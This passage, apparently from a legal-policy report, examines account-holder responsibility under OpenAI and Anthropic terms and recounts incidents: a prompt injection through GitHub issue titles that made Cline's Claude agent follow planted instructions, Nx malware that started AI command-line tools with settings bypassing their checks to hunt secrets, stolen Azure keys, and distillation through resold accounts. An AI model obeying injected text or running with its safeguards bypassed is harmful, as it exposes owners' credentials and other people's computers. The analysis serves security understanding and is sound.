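Identifying the app is most useful when many accounts are involved. Suppose an intruder takes over an app with 2,000 connected subscribers and sends one fraudulent prompt through each account. If the app has its own tokens, the provider can see that all the calls came through it and suspend the app without suspending the subscribers. If the app had borrowed Codex's login, the provider would see 2,000 apparent Codex users and might suspend them all before noticing that they were connected to the same app.

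A token does not prove that the app's maker sent the call. Unless the provider adds further checks, anyone who copies the token can use it, just as with an API key. A legitimate app can also pass along text from a customer or a document. The token narrows the search to one app, and tracing the prompt further requires that app's own records.

Ana's position therefore depends on how the note-taking app connected to her plan. If it used subscription sharing, her provider may be able to match the email about the builder's bank account to the app and ask its maker to check for an intruder. Ana would have good evidence that she didn't write the prompt, and could disconnect the app. If it borrowed Codex's login, it would look from the log as if Ana had asked Codex for the email, and she would need the app's records to show otherwise. With a Claude plan, the app would have broken Anthropic's rules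 by connecting at all, and Ana might lose her account over the connection before anyone heard about Ben. If the maker had followed those rules and used its own API key, the provider would have gone to the maker first. None of these arrangements would have stopped the email. Even a strict spending limit would not have blocked it, because a 200-word reply costs about a third of a credit at the GPT-6 Astra rate in OpenAI's Word tool.

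## What providers' terms say about use by others

OpenAI and Anthropic both make account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. Neither company's standard terms contain an exception for hacked accounts, even after the holder reports the problem. Other clauses are narrower, and some depend on what a customer knew or who wrote the prompt. All of these clauses apply only between the provider and the people who agreed to them. Ana can lose her account under them, but they don't decide whether Ben gets his money back.

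### Which contract applies

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, cover individual ChatGPT users, except residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, who have their own version. A separate Services Agreement covers the API and ChatGPT's business plans. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular features and override either contract if they conflict with it.

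Similarly, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, cover its individual plans, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys and plans for organisations. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the commercial terms to 17 June 2025 and had recorded no change by October 2026.

Under both companies' terms, which contract applies depends more on the product than on the kind of person using it. A hobbyist who buys an API key comes under the business contract. A programmer using Claude Code can switch contracts by changing a setting, because the tool falls under the consumer terms when it runs on a Pro or Max plan and under the commercial terms when it runs through the API, according to Anthropic's index of its legal documents.

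### All activity under the account

OpenAI makes consumers "responsible for all activities that occur under your account". Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms use almost the same words. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has an equivalent clause. OpenAI has since updated that agreement, but a version that the US government approved in April 2026 for its own purchases keeps the clause.

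Read literally, the wording covers Ana whether a prompt is sent by her, an app she approved or a thief. It doesn't depend on fault, knowledge or permission.

Anthropic requires consumers to report unauthorised access immediately, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require business customers to report it promptly. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no such duty, although its help page advises people with compromised accounts to change their password and turn on two-factor authentication. None of these documents states that the holder's responsibility ends with the report. If Ana reports a theft at noon and the provider is slow to act, her contract does not clearly protect her from charges for use that afternoon. OpenAI may still return credits once it confirms that they were lost to unauthorised use.

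The contracts also don't define "responsible". Being responsible presumably includes paying for the use, and Anthropic's commercial terms separately make the customer responsible for fees its account incurs. It probably also lets the provider treat another user's violation as the account holder's own. It is less clear whether it includes paying for harm to outsiders, because the contracts deal with that in separate clauses, some of which are narrower.

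### Other people's prompts, and agents

Anthropic's consumer terms are less strict about prompts than about account activity. A user is responsible for "all Inputs you submit", which may not include a prompt from a malicious server. Anthropic also assigns responsibility for third-party content to whoever provides it to the service, and acknowledges that such content may appear in inputs. Someone in Ana's position could therefore argue that she isn't responsible for a stranger's text. Anthropic could reply that the account-activity clause still covers that text, and the terms don't settle which clause prevails. The stranger may also never have agreed to the terms that assign them responsibility.

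For agents, Anthropic makes the user responsible for all "Actions", its word for things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software.

OpenAI added its own agent clause at the end of September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The clause makes users responsible for what OpenAI's agents, which the company calls dots, do and share on their behalf. Users must also oversee the agents as appropriate to the task and its potential consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing the agents' communications. They are responsible for any purchases an agent makes and must promptly raise errors with the bank or payment company.

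The oversight duty resembles a duty of care, since a user could meet it and still suffer a bad result. The responsibility for actions applies even to a careful user, though the words "on your behalf" might limit it. If an injected instruction leads an agent to send its owner's private files to a stranger, the owner could argue that the agent was not acting on their behalf because it used their access against their wishes. OpenAI has not written an exception for manipulated agents, so this argument might fail.

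### Sharing and resale

OpenAI forbids consumers from sharing their credentials or making their account available to anyone else. However, its service terms expressly allow subscription sharing, where users connect their accounts, including some features, to other services. The service terms prevail in a conflict, so Ana did nothing wrong by connecting an approved app. Under the subscription sharing clause, the information she shares is subject to the app's own terms. The clause doesn't specify who is responsible for the prompts the app sends, so the general rule about account activity presumably still applies.

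Anthropic also forbids consumers from sharing a login or API key. They may not access the service by automated means unless they have an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

Business customers can offer the model to others inside their own products, but they can't sell access to their account. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a shop may charge people for an AI help tool but may not lease its account or buy, sell or transfer API keys. Anthropic forbids resale without its express approval and forbids customers to help anyone else attempt it.

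These sharing bans depend more on the holder's conduct than the account-activity clause does. If a thief copies a key from a locked computer, the holder has not shared it. A programmer who accidentally publishes a key is a harder case, because the terms don't specify whether carelessness counts as making an account available. The account-activity clause applies even when the holder has clearly not broken the sharing ban.

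### A business and its end users

A business that builds on a model has to answer for people the provider may never deal with. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the customer responsible for anyone who uses the model through its application, and the customer may not "permit" them to break the law or OpenAI's policies. The responsibility clause is not limited to misuse the customer permits, so it would not help a customer much to argue that it forbids misuse and tries to stop it. The current service terms also require API customers to "ensure" that end users follow OpenAI's documentation.

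Anthropic's commercial terms require both the customer and its users to follow its usage policy. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate some models as "Covered Models" and keep and review their prompts and replies, even if it had agreed to different retention rules with the customer. A business that uses one of these models therefore can't rely on an earlier zero-retention agreement when it tells its users what Anthropic will keep.

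ConductAtlas describes the Anthropic usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 as covering the end users of other companies' products. A shopper using a store's help chat may not know the policy exists, so Anthropic's practical remedy is against the store. The store can make shoppers accept similar rules in its own terms. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows a more targeted response when end users have accounts. OpenAI can ask the business to suspend the user who broke the rules, and can suspend that user itself if the business doesn't.

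### Apps and servers

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that they add apps at their own risk. It warns them in capitals not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for third-party services in both its consumer and commercial terms.

The warning is reasonable advice about dubious apps, but it offers little protection when an intruder gets into an honest company's server. Ana could read every policy the note-taking company publishes and still not learn about the intruder.

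OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, updated on 17 December 2025, cover developers whose apps connect to OpenAI's services, including through MCP servers. The developer is solely responsible for the app, must take reasonable security measures and must promptly report breaches. The app must not deceive users or pose a security threat to anyone. A developer might therefore take reasonable security measures and still break the terms because the app poses a threat.

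OpenAI's terms for app developers bind anyone who creates an app or explicitly agrees to them. They classify someone who publishes an app as an independent developer rather than an OpenAI customer, so OpenAI can hold developers to its rules without charging them for model use. But someone who puts an MCP server online for any client to use may never have agreed to anything with OpenAI.

The developer terms count custom connectors made in ChatGPT's developer mode as apps, and the service terms make whoever adds a custom app responsible for its compliance. Under this wording, Ana could take on a developer's duties by connecting a stranger's server to ChatGPT, even though she can't inspect it. OpenAI may not have had this case in mind.

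Developers who submit an MCP server to Anthropic's directory agree to separate terms. They guarantee that the server's ordinary use complies with the law and with Anthropic's directory policy. An earlier version of the terms also required them to cover Anthropic's losses from claims about the server. The terms don't apply to operators who never submit their servers.

### Indemnities, caps and suspension

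An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If Ben sued a provider over the email, an indemnity could let the provider pass the cost to its customer. A liability cap limits what one party to the contract can recover from the other.

| Contract | Third-party claims the customer must cover | Usual cap on what the provider owes the customer | When the provider may suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|
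| OpenAI, consumer | None, unless the customer is a business or organisation | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | A breach, a legal requirement, or use that could cause harm |
| Anthropic, consumer | Claims related to a breach, or to use or alleged use of the service | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | At any time, without notice |
| OpenAI, business (2025) | Claims related to use that breaks the agreement, or to the customer's applications or content | 12 months' payments | A breach, a legal requirement, or a security emergency |
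| Anthropic, business | Claims related to inputs from the customer or its users, or to their use in violation of its policies | 12 months' payments | Several grounds, including a reasonable belief that there is an attack or a violation |

For a private person, the terms differ most on indemnity. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations to indemnify it, and ConductAtlas quotes a Google clause that is also addressed to business users. Anthropic asks individuals to indemnify it too, and its clause covers their "alleged use" of the service, so an accusation could be enough to trigger it. ConductAtlas notes that courts in some places may not enforce such a clause against consumers, and that EU consumer law may limit it.

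Anthropic's commercial indemnity may be narrower than its consumer one when a thief uses the account. Anthropic defines inputs as submissions by the customer or its users, and users as the people to whom the customer makes its products available. A thief with a stolen key is neither the customer nor one of its users. The customer would still be responsible for activity under its account but could argue that it owes no indemnity for the thief's prompts. This argument would be harder to make under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which covers any use "in violation of this Agreement" without specifying whose.

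The providers' promises to business customers cover only intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model's output copied a novel, so they would not cover Ben's loss. Both providers withdraw this protection if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing.

If Ana pays $20 a month, the consumer caps would normally limit her recovery to $240 from OpenAI after a year, or $120 from Anthropic after six months. They don't limit what she might owe the provider. The business caps apply to both sides but don't limit the indemnities, so a small company that spends $50 a month on a model could owe far more than it has paid.

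None of the suspension clauses requires the provider to show that the account holder was at fault. This is defensible for a short suspension, because a provider that detects a stolen key needs to stop the thief before working out what happened, but it is less defensible if the account stays closed. In its 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice, keep an emergency suspension narrow and restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic makes business customers a similar promise about notice and restoring access, but accepts no liability for their losses during the suspension. Both companies let consumers appeal, but neither promises in its consumer contract to restore an account once the holder has removed the intruder.

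A large enough customer can negotiate these terms. In the version for US government buyers, OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it and removed policy breaches as a ground for suspending the service. Ana can use the service only if she accepts the standard terms.

### One email by three routes

Suppose an intruder controls the note-taking app's server and requests the email about the builder's bank account. Who the provider's customer is depends on how the app reaches the model.

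| Route | The provider's customer | Who breached what | Whose access the provider may cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app uses its own API key | The app's maker | The provider can hold the maker to the ban on fraudulent use; Ana breached nothing | The maker's, which would stop the app's AI features for all its users |
| The app uses Ana's shared ChatGPT plan | Ana, while the maker is subject to OpenAI's separate sign-in terms | OpenAI can treat the fraudulent use as Ana's; the maker may also have broken the sign-in terms | Ana's, the app's, or both |
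| The server uses sampling | Ana, if the AI program on her laptop runs on her account | The provider can treat the fraudulent use as Ana's; the server's operator breached nothing unless it had agreed to the provider's terms | Ana's; the operator may have no access to lose |

The intruder does the same thing each time, yet Ana is uninvolved in the first case and first in line in the third.

OpenAI's consumer terms state that people agree to them by using the service, so OpenAI could argue that anyone who uses a stolen login has accepted them. A court might reject this argument, and it would be of little use against someone nobody can identify. It is weaker still against someone who writes a web page containing an injected instruction, because that person has not used the service in any ordinary sense.

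### Is it fair to hold the account holder responsible?

Providers have good practical reasons for the account-activity clause. The account holder is often the only person they can identify, and controls the passwords, keys and connected apps. Holders who expect to pay for misuse have a reason to protect these credentials and apps. An exception for use by others would also invite false claims from customers who want to avoid a bill, because a provider that sees only a valid key can't easily tell whether the customer or a thief used it.

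This reasoning suits a business with an API key. The business can restrict the key to its own network addresses, record which user sent each prompt and block users who misuse the service. Ana has far fewer options. She could have refused to connect the app or set a lower limit, but she may have had no way to see the prompt. Holding her responsible gives her a reason to avoid all connected apps, including good ones, and does nothing to make the app's maker secure its server.

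It still makes sense for the provider to contact her first. The provider can reasonably expect her to answer questions, disconnect the app and accept losing her allowance up to the limit she set. But if she could neither see nor prevent the prompt, the fact that she is easy to find is a poor reason to close her account permanently or charge her for a stranger's loss.

Providers could end an account holder's responsibility for new use once the holder reports a theft, because the provider can then disable the stolen credential. This would treat victims better while keeping most of the incentive to take care, and it would encourage people to report. At present, an Anthropic consumer who discovers an intruder must report it immediately, with no promise of relief, and might reasonably fear losing the account.

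### Why Ana's contract doesn't settle Ben's claim

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Ana promised her provider, not Ben, that she would be responsible for her account, so that promise doesn't by itself give Ben a right to sue her. Ben also never agreed to the provider's liability cap or to private arbitration, which OpenAI's customers generally must use for disputes, so those clauses should not restrict him.

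Some contracts give rights to outsiders. OpenAI names its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors as beneficiaries of its liability limits, and Anthropic has a similar clause for its affiliates and suppliers. Neither company includes people harmed through a customer's account.

Ben therefore needs a claim under the general law, which would depend on what each party did and what duties it owed him. The contracts might be evidence. For example, if the app's maker had promised OpenAI reasonable security, that could help show that the maker understood the risk of an intruder.

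If Ben won and a court ordered OpenAI to pay him $4,000, the contracts would affect whether OpenAI could recover the money from someone else. If the app had used its own API key, OpenAI could seek the money from the app's maker under the business indemnity. If the app had used Ana's ChatGPT plan, OpenAI could not seek indemnity from her under the consumer terms, because she is an individual. But if the email came through sampling and Ana had given the program on her laptop her own OpenAI API key, the business contract would apply to her, and OpenAI could ask her to pay.

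## Use without permission: injected instructions and stolen keys

Providers' contracts make account holders responsible for an intruder's use as well as their own. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders ran models on other people's accounts without permission. One attacker wrote instructions for a company's own agent, another spread malware that started AI tools on its victims' computers, and a group sold the use of stolen keys. In a fourth case, resellers opened accounts for strangers to use, which the provider had forbidden.

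### Cline: an agent that read strangers' messages

Cline is an open-source AI assistant that programmers install in a code editor or run from the command line. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can report a bug by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that ran whenever someone opened an issue. The job started Anthropic's Claude Code on a GitHub machine and prompted it to analyse the issue and respond. It used Cline's own Anthropic API key.

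*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains the weakness. Any GitHub user could start the agent, which could run commands on the machine. The job pasted the GitHub issue's title into the prompt, so an instruction in the title reached the model alongside Cline's own instructions. Khan tested this on a copy of the project, using a personal API key, and Claude carried out the planted instruction every time.

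An agent that answers strangers lets them use its owner's model, because their messages make it run. Anyone who opened an issue, even an honest bug report, decided when Cline's agent ran and wrote part of its prompt, and Cline paid Anthropic for the result. Someone who wanted free text could have asked for it in an issue and perhaps read the answer in the agent's reply. A shop with a help chatbot accepts the same exposure, but its chatbot may be able to do little except talk. Cline's agent could run commands, so it also gave strangers the use of a computer.

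The harm a stranger could then do depended on what that computer could reach. The job had limited rights over Cline's code, but it held the Anthropic key, which an attacker could have copied and used elsewhere. It also shared temporary storage with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant files in that storage to run their own code in the nightly job and steal the tokens Cline used to publish its software. According to Khan, those tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

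Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, including with a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but Cline did not act on any of the reports. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes.

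By then somebody had already used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found an issue from 28 January whose title closely followed tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project. The account that opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error".

Cline replaced its publishing credentials after Khan's post but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry where programmers download JavaScript packages. It checked a page for active tokens and saw none, but that page did not show the exposed one. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

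At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was the same as the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Anthropic and Google had been trying to keep off their subscriptions. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was downloaded about 4,000 times and that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had seen a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

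Cline called the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That description is generous, since these people had not chosen to install an agent. The attacker could also have used the same token to deliver real malware, and Willison (2026) was thankful that the attack went no further.

### Whose name was on the Cline attack

Cline paid for the agent's calls, including those the attacker triggered, although a single run would have cost little. Anthropic's log would presumably have shown Cline's key, a genuine copy of Claude Code and a prompt that began with Cline's instructions. Nothing in the key or the program would have pointed to an outsider, so to detect the attack Anthropic would have had to read the issue's title and recognise it as an instruction.

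Cline may be in a worse contractual position than the owner of a stolen key. Anthropic's commercial indemnity extends to prompts from a customer's users. Cline had made its agent available to everyone on GitHub, so a person who opened an issue, unlike a thief with a copied key, might count as a user.

The npm registry also listed version 2.3.0 under Cline's own publishing account, according to StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems. Earlier legitimate releases had come from an automated process that left a signed record tying each package to its source code. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, so a careful reader could suspect a stolen credential.

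Only GitHub had a record of the attacker's own account, which was named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the "i". The issue has since disappeared from the site, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity. The archive also showed that the account had probed a test project of the software company New Relic shortly before. Bargury concluded from this that the account belonged to someone who looks for security flaws for rewards.

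Bargury did not learn who the person was. Bargury attributes the January account and the February release to the same actor with high confidence. That is a reasonable inference, but Cline says only that a third party used the token. Bargury could trace the attack this far only because the agent took its input in public. If the attacker had sent the same instruction in a private email, an outside investigator would have had no archive to search.

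### Nx: malware that used its victims' AI tools

An attacker who injects instructions through a malicious MCP server or a GitHub issue has to get a model that is working for someone else to follow them. The attacker behind the Nx compromise avoided this difficulty by running malware on the victims' computers, where it could start an AI tool just as the victim would.

Nx is a system for building JavaScript software. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) put its downloads at about 4 million a week. Malicious versions appeared on npm at about 10:32 p.m. UTC on 26 August 2025 and stayed there for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), of StepSecurity. A script inside them ran as soon as a programmer installed the package. It searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and other secrets, and for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Google's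 Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q.

If the script found an AI command-line tool, it tried to have the tool search the computer for sensitive files. Such tools normally have checks that stop them from doing risky things unasked. Snyk, another security company, found that the malware started them with settings meant to bypass those checks. Kurmi called it the first documented case of malware using such tools this way.

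Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method with "living off the land", in which an intruder uses trusted programs that are already on a computer. An AI tool suits this well because the programmer has probably signed in to it and given it access to files, and the attacker can describe what to look for in ordinary language without paying for a model.

In the Nx case, the malware put its prompt where the user's own instructions go, so the model had no reason to treat it as a stranger's. This was not quite prompt injection, which is what happened in the Cline case, where the model was given a stranger's text to read and followed it as an instruction. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from other text would have been exposed to the Nx attack. The model might have refused because the request looked like theft, or the tool's developer might have required a person to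 confirm before the checks could be turned off.

Any call that reached a provider would have counted against the plan or API key of the account holder, who in this case was also the person harmed. One search uses little of a monthly allowance, so the charge was minor compared with the theft of credentials, which Okta counts in the thousands.

Anyone who read a single account's log at the provider could reasonably have concluded that the victim wrote the prompt, because the Nx malware called from the victim's computer, over the victim's connection, through a genuine program. A thief who copies an API key, by contrast, often calls from an unfamiliar network with unfamiliar software. The victim's computer held better evidence, since it might show that the package had arrived moments earlier. A provider that searched many accounts at once might also have noticed similar prompts on all of them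 during the same few hours.

Security companies worked out which versions were malicious and what the script did. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the attacker. Snyk advised anyone who had installed an affected version to replace their credentials immediately and search GitHub for repositories with a name associated with the attack. The credentials on a programmer's computer are likely to include keys for AI models.

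### Storm-2139: selling the use of stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys were for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys had been stolen. This account comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains allegations, not findings by a court.

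According to the complaint, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 offered a simple program for writing image prompts. The program sent each prompt to a relay server, which attached a stolen key, forwarded the prompt to Microsoft, and sent back the picture. Users did not have to find a key or write code, and Microsoft's systems received a valid key that belonged to a paying customer. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

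How the group obtained the keys is less clear. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on 27 February 2025, says that the group collected credentials that customers had exposed in public sources. In its complaint of the same date, Microsoft says that it does not know precisely how the group obtained all of the keys. This matters to the customers because a company that left a key in published code was careless, but one whose key was stolen from a well-protected system may not have been.

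Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The amended complaint names four:

- Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran
- Alan Krysiak, who appears to live in the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, who appears to live in Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, who appears to live in Vietnam

Microsoft alleges that they built or supplied the tools, and makes a similar allegation about an unnamed person in Austria. It describes seven more unnamed defendants as users. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to refile them.

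Three of the seven users apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft sued them because they used its computers without permission. Their prompts might never have set off a filter, in which case the key's owner could have learned of the theft only from the bill.

The complaint makes seven claims:

1. The defendants accessed protected computers without authorisation, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
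2. They got round the technical measures that protect Microsoft's copyrighted software, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).
3. They supplied others with tools for doing so, under the same act.
4. They distributed images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source, which is a false designation of origin under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law.
5. They took part in racketeering, based on wire fraud and the fraudulent use of access credentials.
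6. They interfered with Microsoft's property, its computers, which the law calls trespass to chattels.
7. They interfered with Microsoft's contracts by draining its customers' accounts.

Microsoft would accept statutory damages instead of its actual losses for each of the two DMCA claims. It asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim for the first 2,500. Microsoft is the only plaintiff, so the customers and the celebrities in the images would have to bring their own claims.

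### How Microsoft found the people

A stolen key identified only the customer who owned it, so Microsoft needed other evidence to find the group. Some of the alleged developers had kept their tools in public code repositories under nicknames. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels began to guess who the unnamed defendants were.

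One person wrote that "Fiz", the nickname Microsoft attributes to Yadegarnia, had accidentally revealed a real first name on two coding sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Several people who Microsoft suspects were members emailed its lawyers to blame one another, while others published the lawyers' personal details. Accusations from people trying to protect themselves are weak evidence unless other evidence supports them. Microsoft says its identifications came from "investigation and discovery", so it presumably had more evidence than the tips.

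The lawsuit therefore produced evidence that the logs could not provide. But a lawsuit would be an expensive way to trace a single fraudulent email. Microsoft was pursuing a large operation with the help of a court order, and it says its staff and outside lawyers spent months on the investigation.

### What happened to the customers

The stolen keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. These customers bore the first loss, because the group used up balances they had paid for. Microsoft cancelled and replaced the keys, and says the group would otherwise have kept using them beyond September 2024. In the complaint, Microsoft treats the customers as victims and does not accuse them of breaking its rules. It does not say whether it refunded them.

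Microsoft's standard contract is less favorable to the customer. Under the heading "End Users", it makes the customer responsible for "any use of the Products that does not comply with this Agreement". A customer could argue from the heading that the clause covers only people it had authorized, but Microsoft could reply that "any use" includes unauthorized use.

Microsoft's ordinary procedure for abuse also begins with the customer. Once its staff confirm that an account has repeatedly produced prohibited material, Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend the customer if the abuse is severe or continues. A company whose stolen key had produced a stream of sexual images could easily meet those conditions. It would then have to show that the prompts came from somebody else, and Microsoft keeps prompts for no more than 30 days under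 this system.

The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case before Judge Michael Nachmanoff. The original defendants were Does 1 to 10, so the newer title suggests that the court accepted Microsoft's changes. No final judgment was known as of December 2026.

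If Microsoft wins damages, it may struggle to collect them from people in four or more countries. Replacing the keys and seizing the website helped the customers more, and neither step required Microsoft to know the defendants' names.

### Resold accounts and the copying of Claude

Storm-2139 used other people's accounts. A reseller can also open its own accounts under false pretences and sell access to them. Strangers then use the accounts with the account holder's consent but without the provider's.

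Anthropic described this trade in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of violating its terms by distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

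| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

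Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. A reseller takes requests from many customers and spreads them over a large pool of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it.

It is hard to tell who is using an account in such a pool. The name on it may be false, and a laboratory, a student and a small business may all have sent prompts through it on the same day. The laboratory's other prompts may have gone through hundreds of different accounts. Each prompt may also look harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many people might. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands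 of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic therefore had to work out who was making the requests by comparing accounts. It looked for shared network addresses, payment methods, timing and other details of the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

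Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because its report describes the request data without reproducing them. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Just Security cited the report alongside OpenAI's statement to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI's statement makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible but does not help confirm the other two.

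It is also unclear who bore the cost. The companies presumably paid the resellers, who paid Anthropic for at least some of the accounts. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. If any of those accounts were free or discounted, Anthropic itself bore part of the cost of the copying.

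The accounts that appeared in the logs to be breaking the rules really were breaking them, unlike Cline's or those of Microsoft's customers. The unrelated customers are harder to judge, because some may have known they were dodging a restriction and others may have thought they had found a cheap supplier. Anthropic can't tell them apart by looking at the account, so they all lose access when Anthropic closes it.

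### How much care the account holder took

Whether it is fair to hold an account holder responsible for misuse depends partly on what they could have known and done beforehand. A court hearing a negligence claim would consider similar factors.

| Account holder | What they chose to do | What would have reduced the risk | When they had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx victim, with an infected machine | Install a well-known package | Delaying updates, or keeping fewer secrets on the computer | Probably only after the malware had run |
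| Owner of a leaked or stolen key | Use a credential that works for anyone who copies it | Checking code before publishing it, and replacing keys regularly | With the first strange bill or abuse notice, unless someone found the key earlier |
| Cline, with a public trigger | Let any GitHub user start an agent that could run commands | Taking away the agent's ability to run commands freely | Almost four weeks before the January attack |
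| Reseller | Sell strangers the use of its accounts | Refusing to do so | From the start, since the provider's terms forbid it |

The Nx victims have the strongest excuse. Software would be much less useful if everyone had to inspect each new version of a trusted tool, and many victims would not have recognised the malicious script if they had looked. Programmers do know that installing a package can run code, and a very cautious one might wait a few days before accepting any update, but Nx's maintainers and the npm registry were in a better position to stop the attack. The excuse weakens once victims hear of the attack, because someone who knowingly leaves a stolen key active for a month has chosen to risk further misuse.

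Microsoft notes that thieves can take keys from secure systems as well as from public code, so a theft does not prove that the owner was careless. It advises customers to check their code, watch who has access to their keys and replace them regularly. For live systems, it recommends Entra ID, a service that controls access by identity and role. Yet keys are the default method for most Azure services. A customer who ignored clear advice is partly to blame, but so is a provider that recommends the safer method and makes the weaker one the default.

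Cline had much more control than either. It let strangers start its agent and chose which tools the agent had. Khan suggested limiting the agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needed, which would still have let it answer issues. The danger was already known, because the company Aikido Security had published research on the same kind of mistake. Most importantly, Khan had told Cline about the problem, and Cline later called its own slow response unacceptable.

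In Cline's defence, it was the victim of a deliberate attack and tried to revoke the stolen token. Its mistake with the token was honest, and a confusing page on npm's site made it worse. This defence is weaker after 10 February, when Cline had been told that somebody still held working credentials. Cline's lapses were also more serious because they put software on other people's computers, whereas an Nx victim who took too few precautions mainly risked their own secrets.

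A reseller intends strangers to use its accounts, so carelessness is the wrong charge. It also has a much weaker claim to ignorance than someone whose key was stolen. When thousands of people share a pool of accounts, the reseller may well not know what each customer is asking for, but it arranged things so that the provider could not find out, and it was the only party that could have checked.

Ana's position is closest to that of the Nx victims, because an intruder took a tool she had reason to trust and used it against her. She would look less careful if she had kept the app connected after hearing about the break-in. The app's maker might be more like Cline. If a researcher had told the company about the hole in its server in January, and it had done nothing before Ben received the email in February, Ben would have good reason to hold the company responsible before Ana.

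## Agents that call other agents

An agent that takes tasks from other agents is designed to work for strangers, so they can use someone else's model without stealing a key or exploiting a security flaw. A request may pass through several such agents, each on a different company's account, and the records may no longer identify the person who made it by the time an agent acts on it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is an open standard for calls between agents. Its developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

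### One call, step by step

Suppose a software company runs an assistant agent for its customers. One customer, Ana, asks it for a hotel room in Lyon for under €150, and it passes the job to a travel company's agent.

1. The assistant fetches the travel agent's Agent Card, a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
2. The assistant sends a message with the request. Its credential, such as an API key or OAuth token, travels in the header of the web request, apart from the message itself. According to Red Hat's *How to enhance Agent2Agent security* (2025), the assistant has to obtain this credential outside A2A, and nobody may publish it in the card.
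3. The travel agent's server checks the credential. It must do this for every request, according to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the project's guide.
4. The server opens a task, which has an ID, a state and a history.
5. The travel agent does the work. If it lacks a permission it needs, it can pause the task and ask.
6. The travel agent returns an artifact, which is A2A's name for whatever a task produces. Here it is a booking confirmation.

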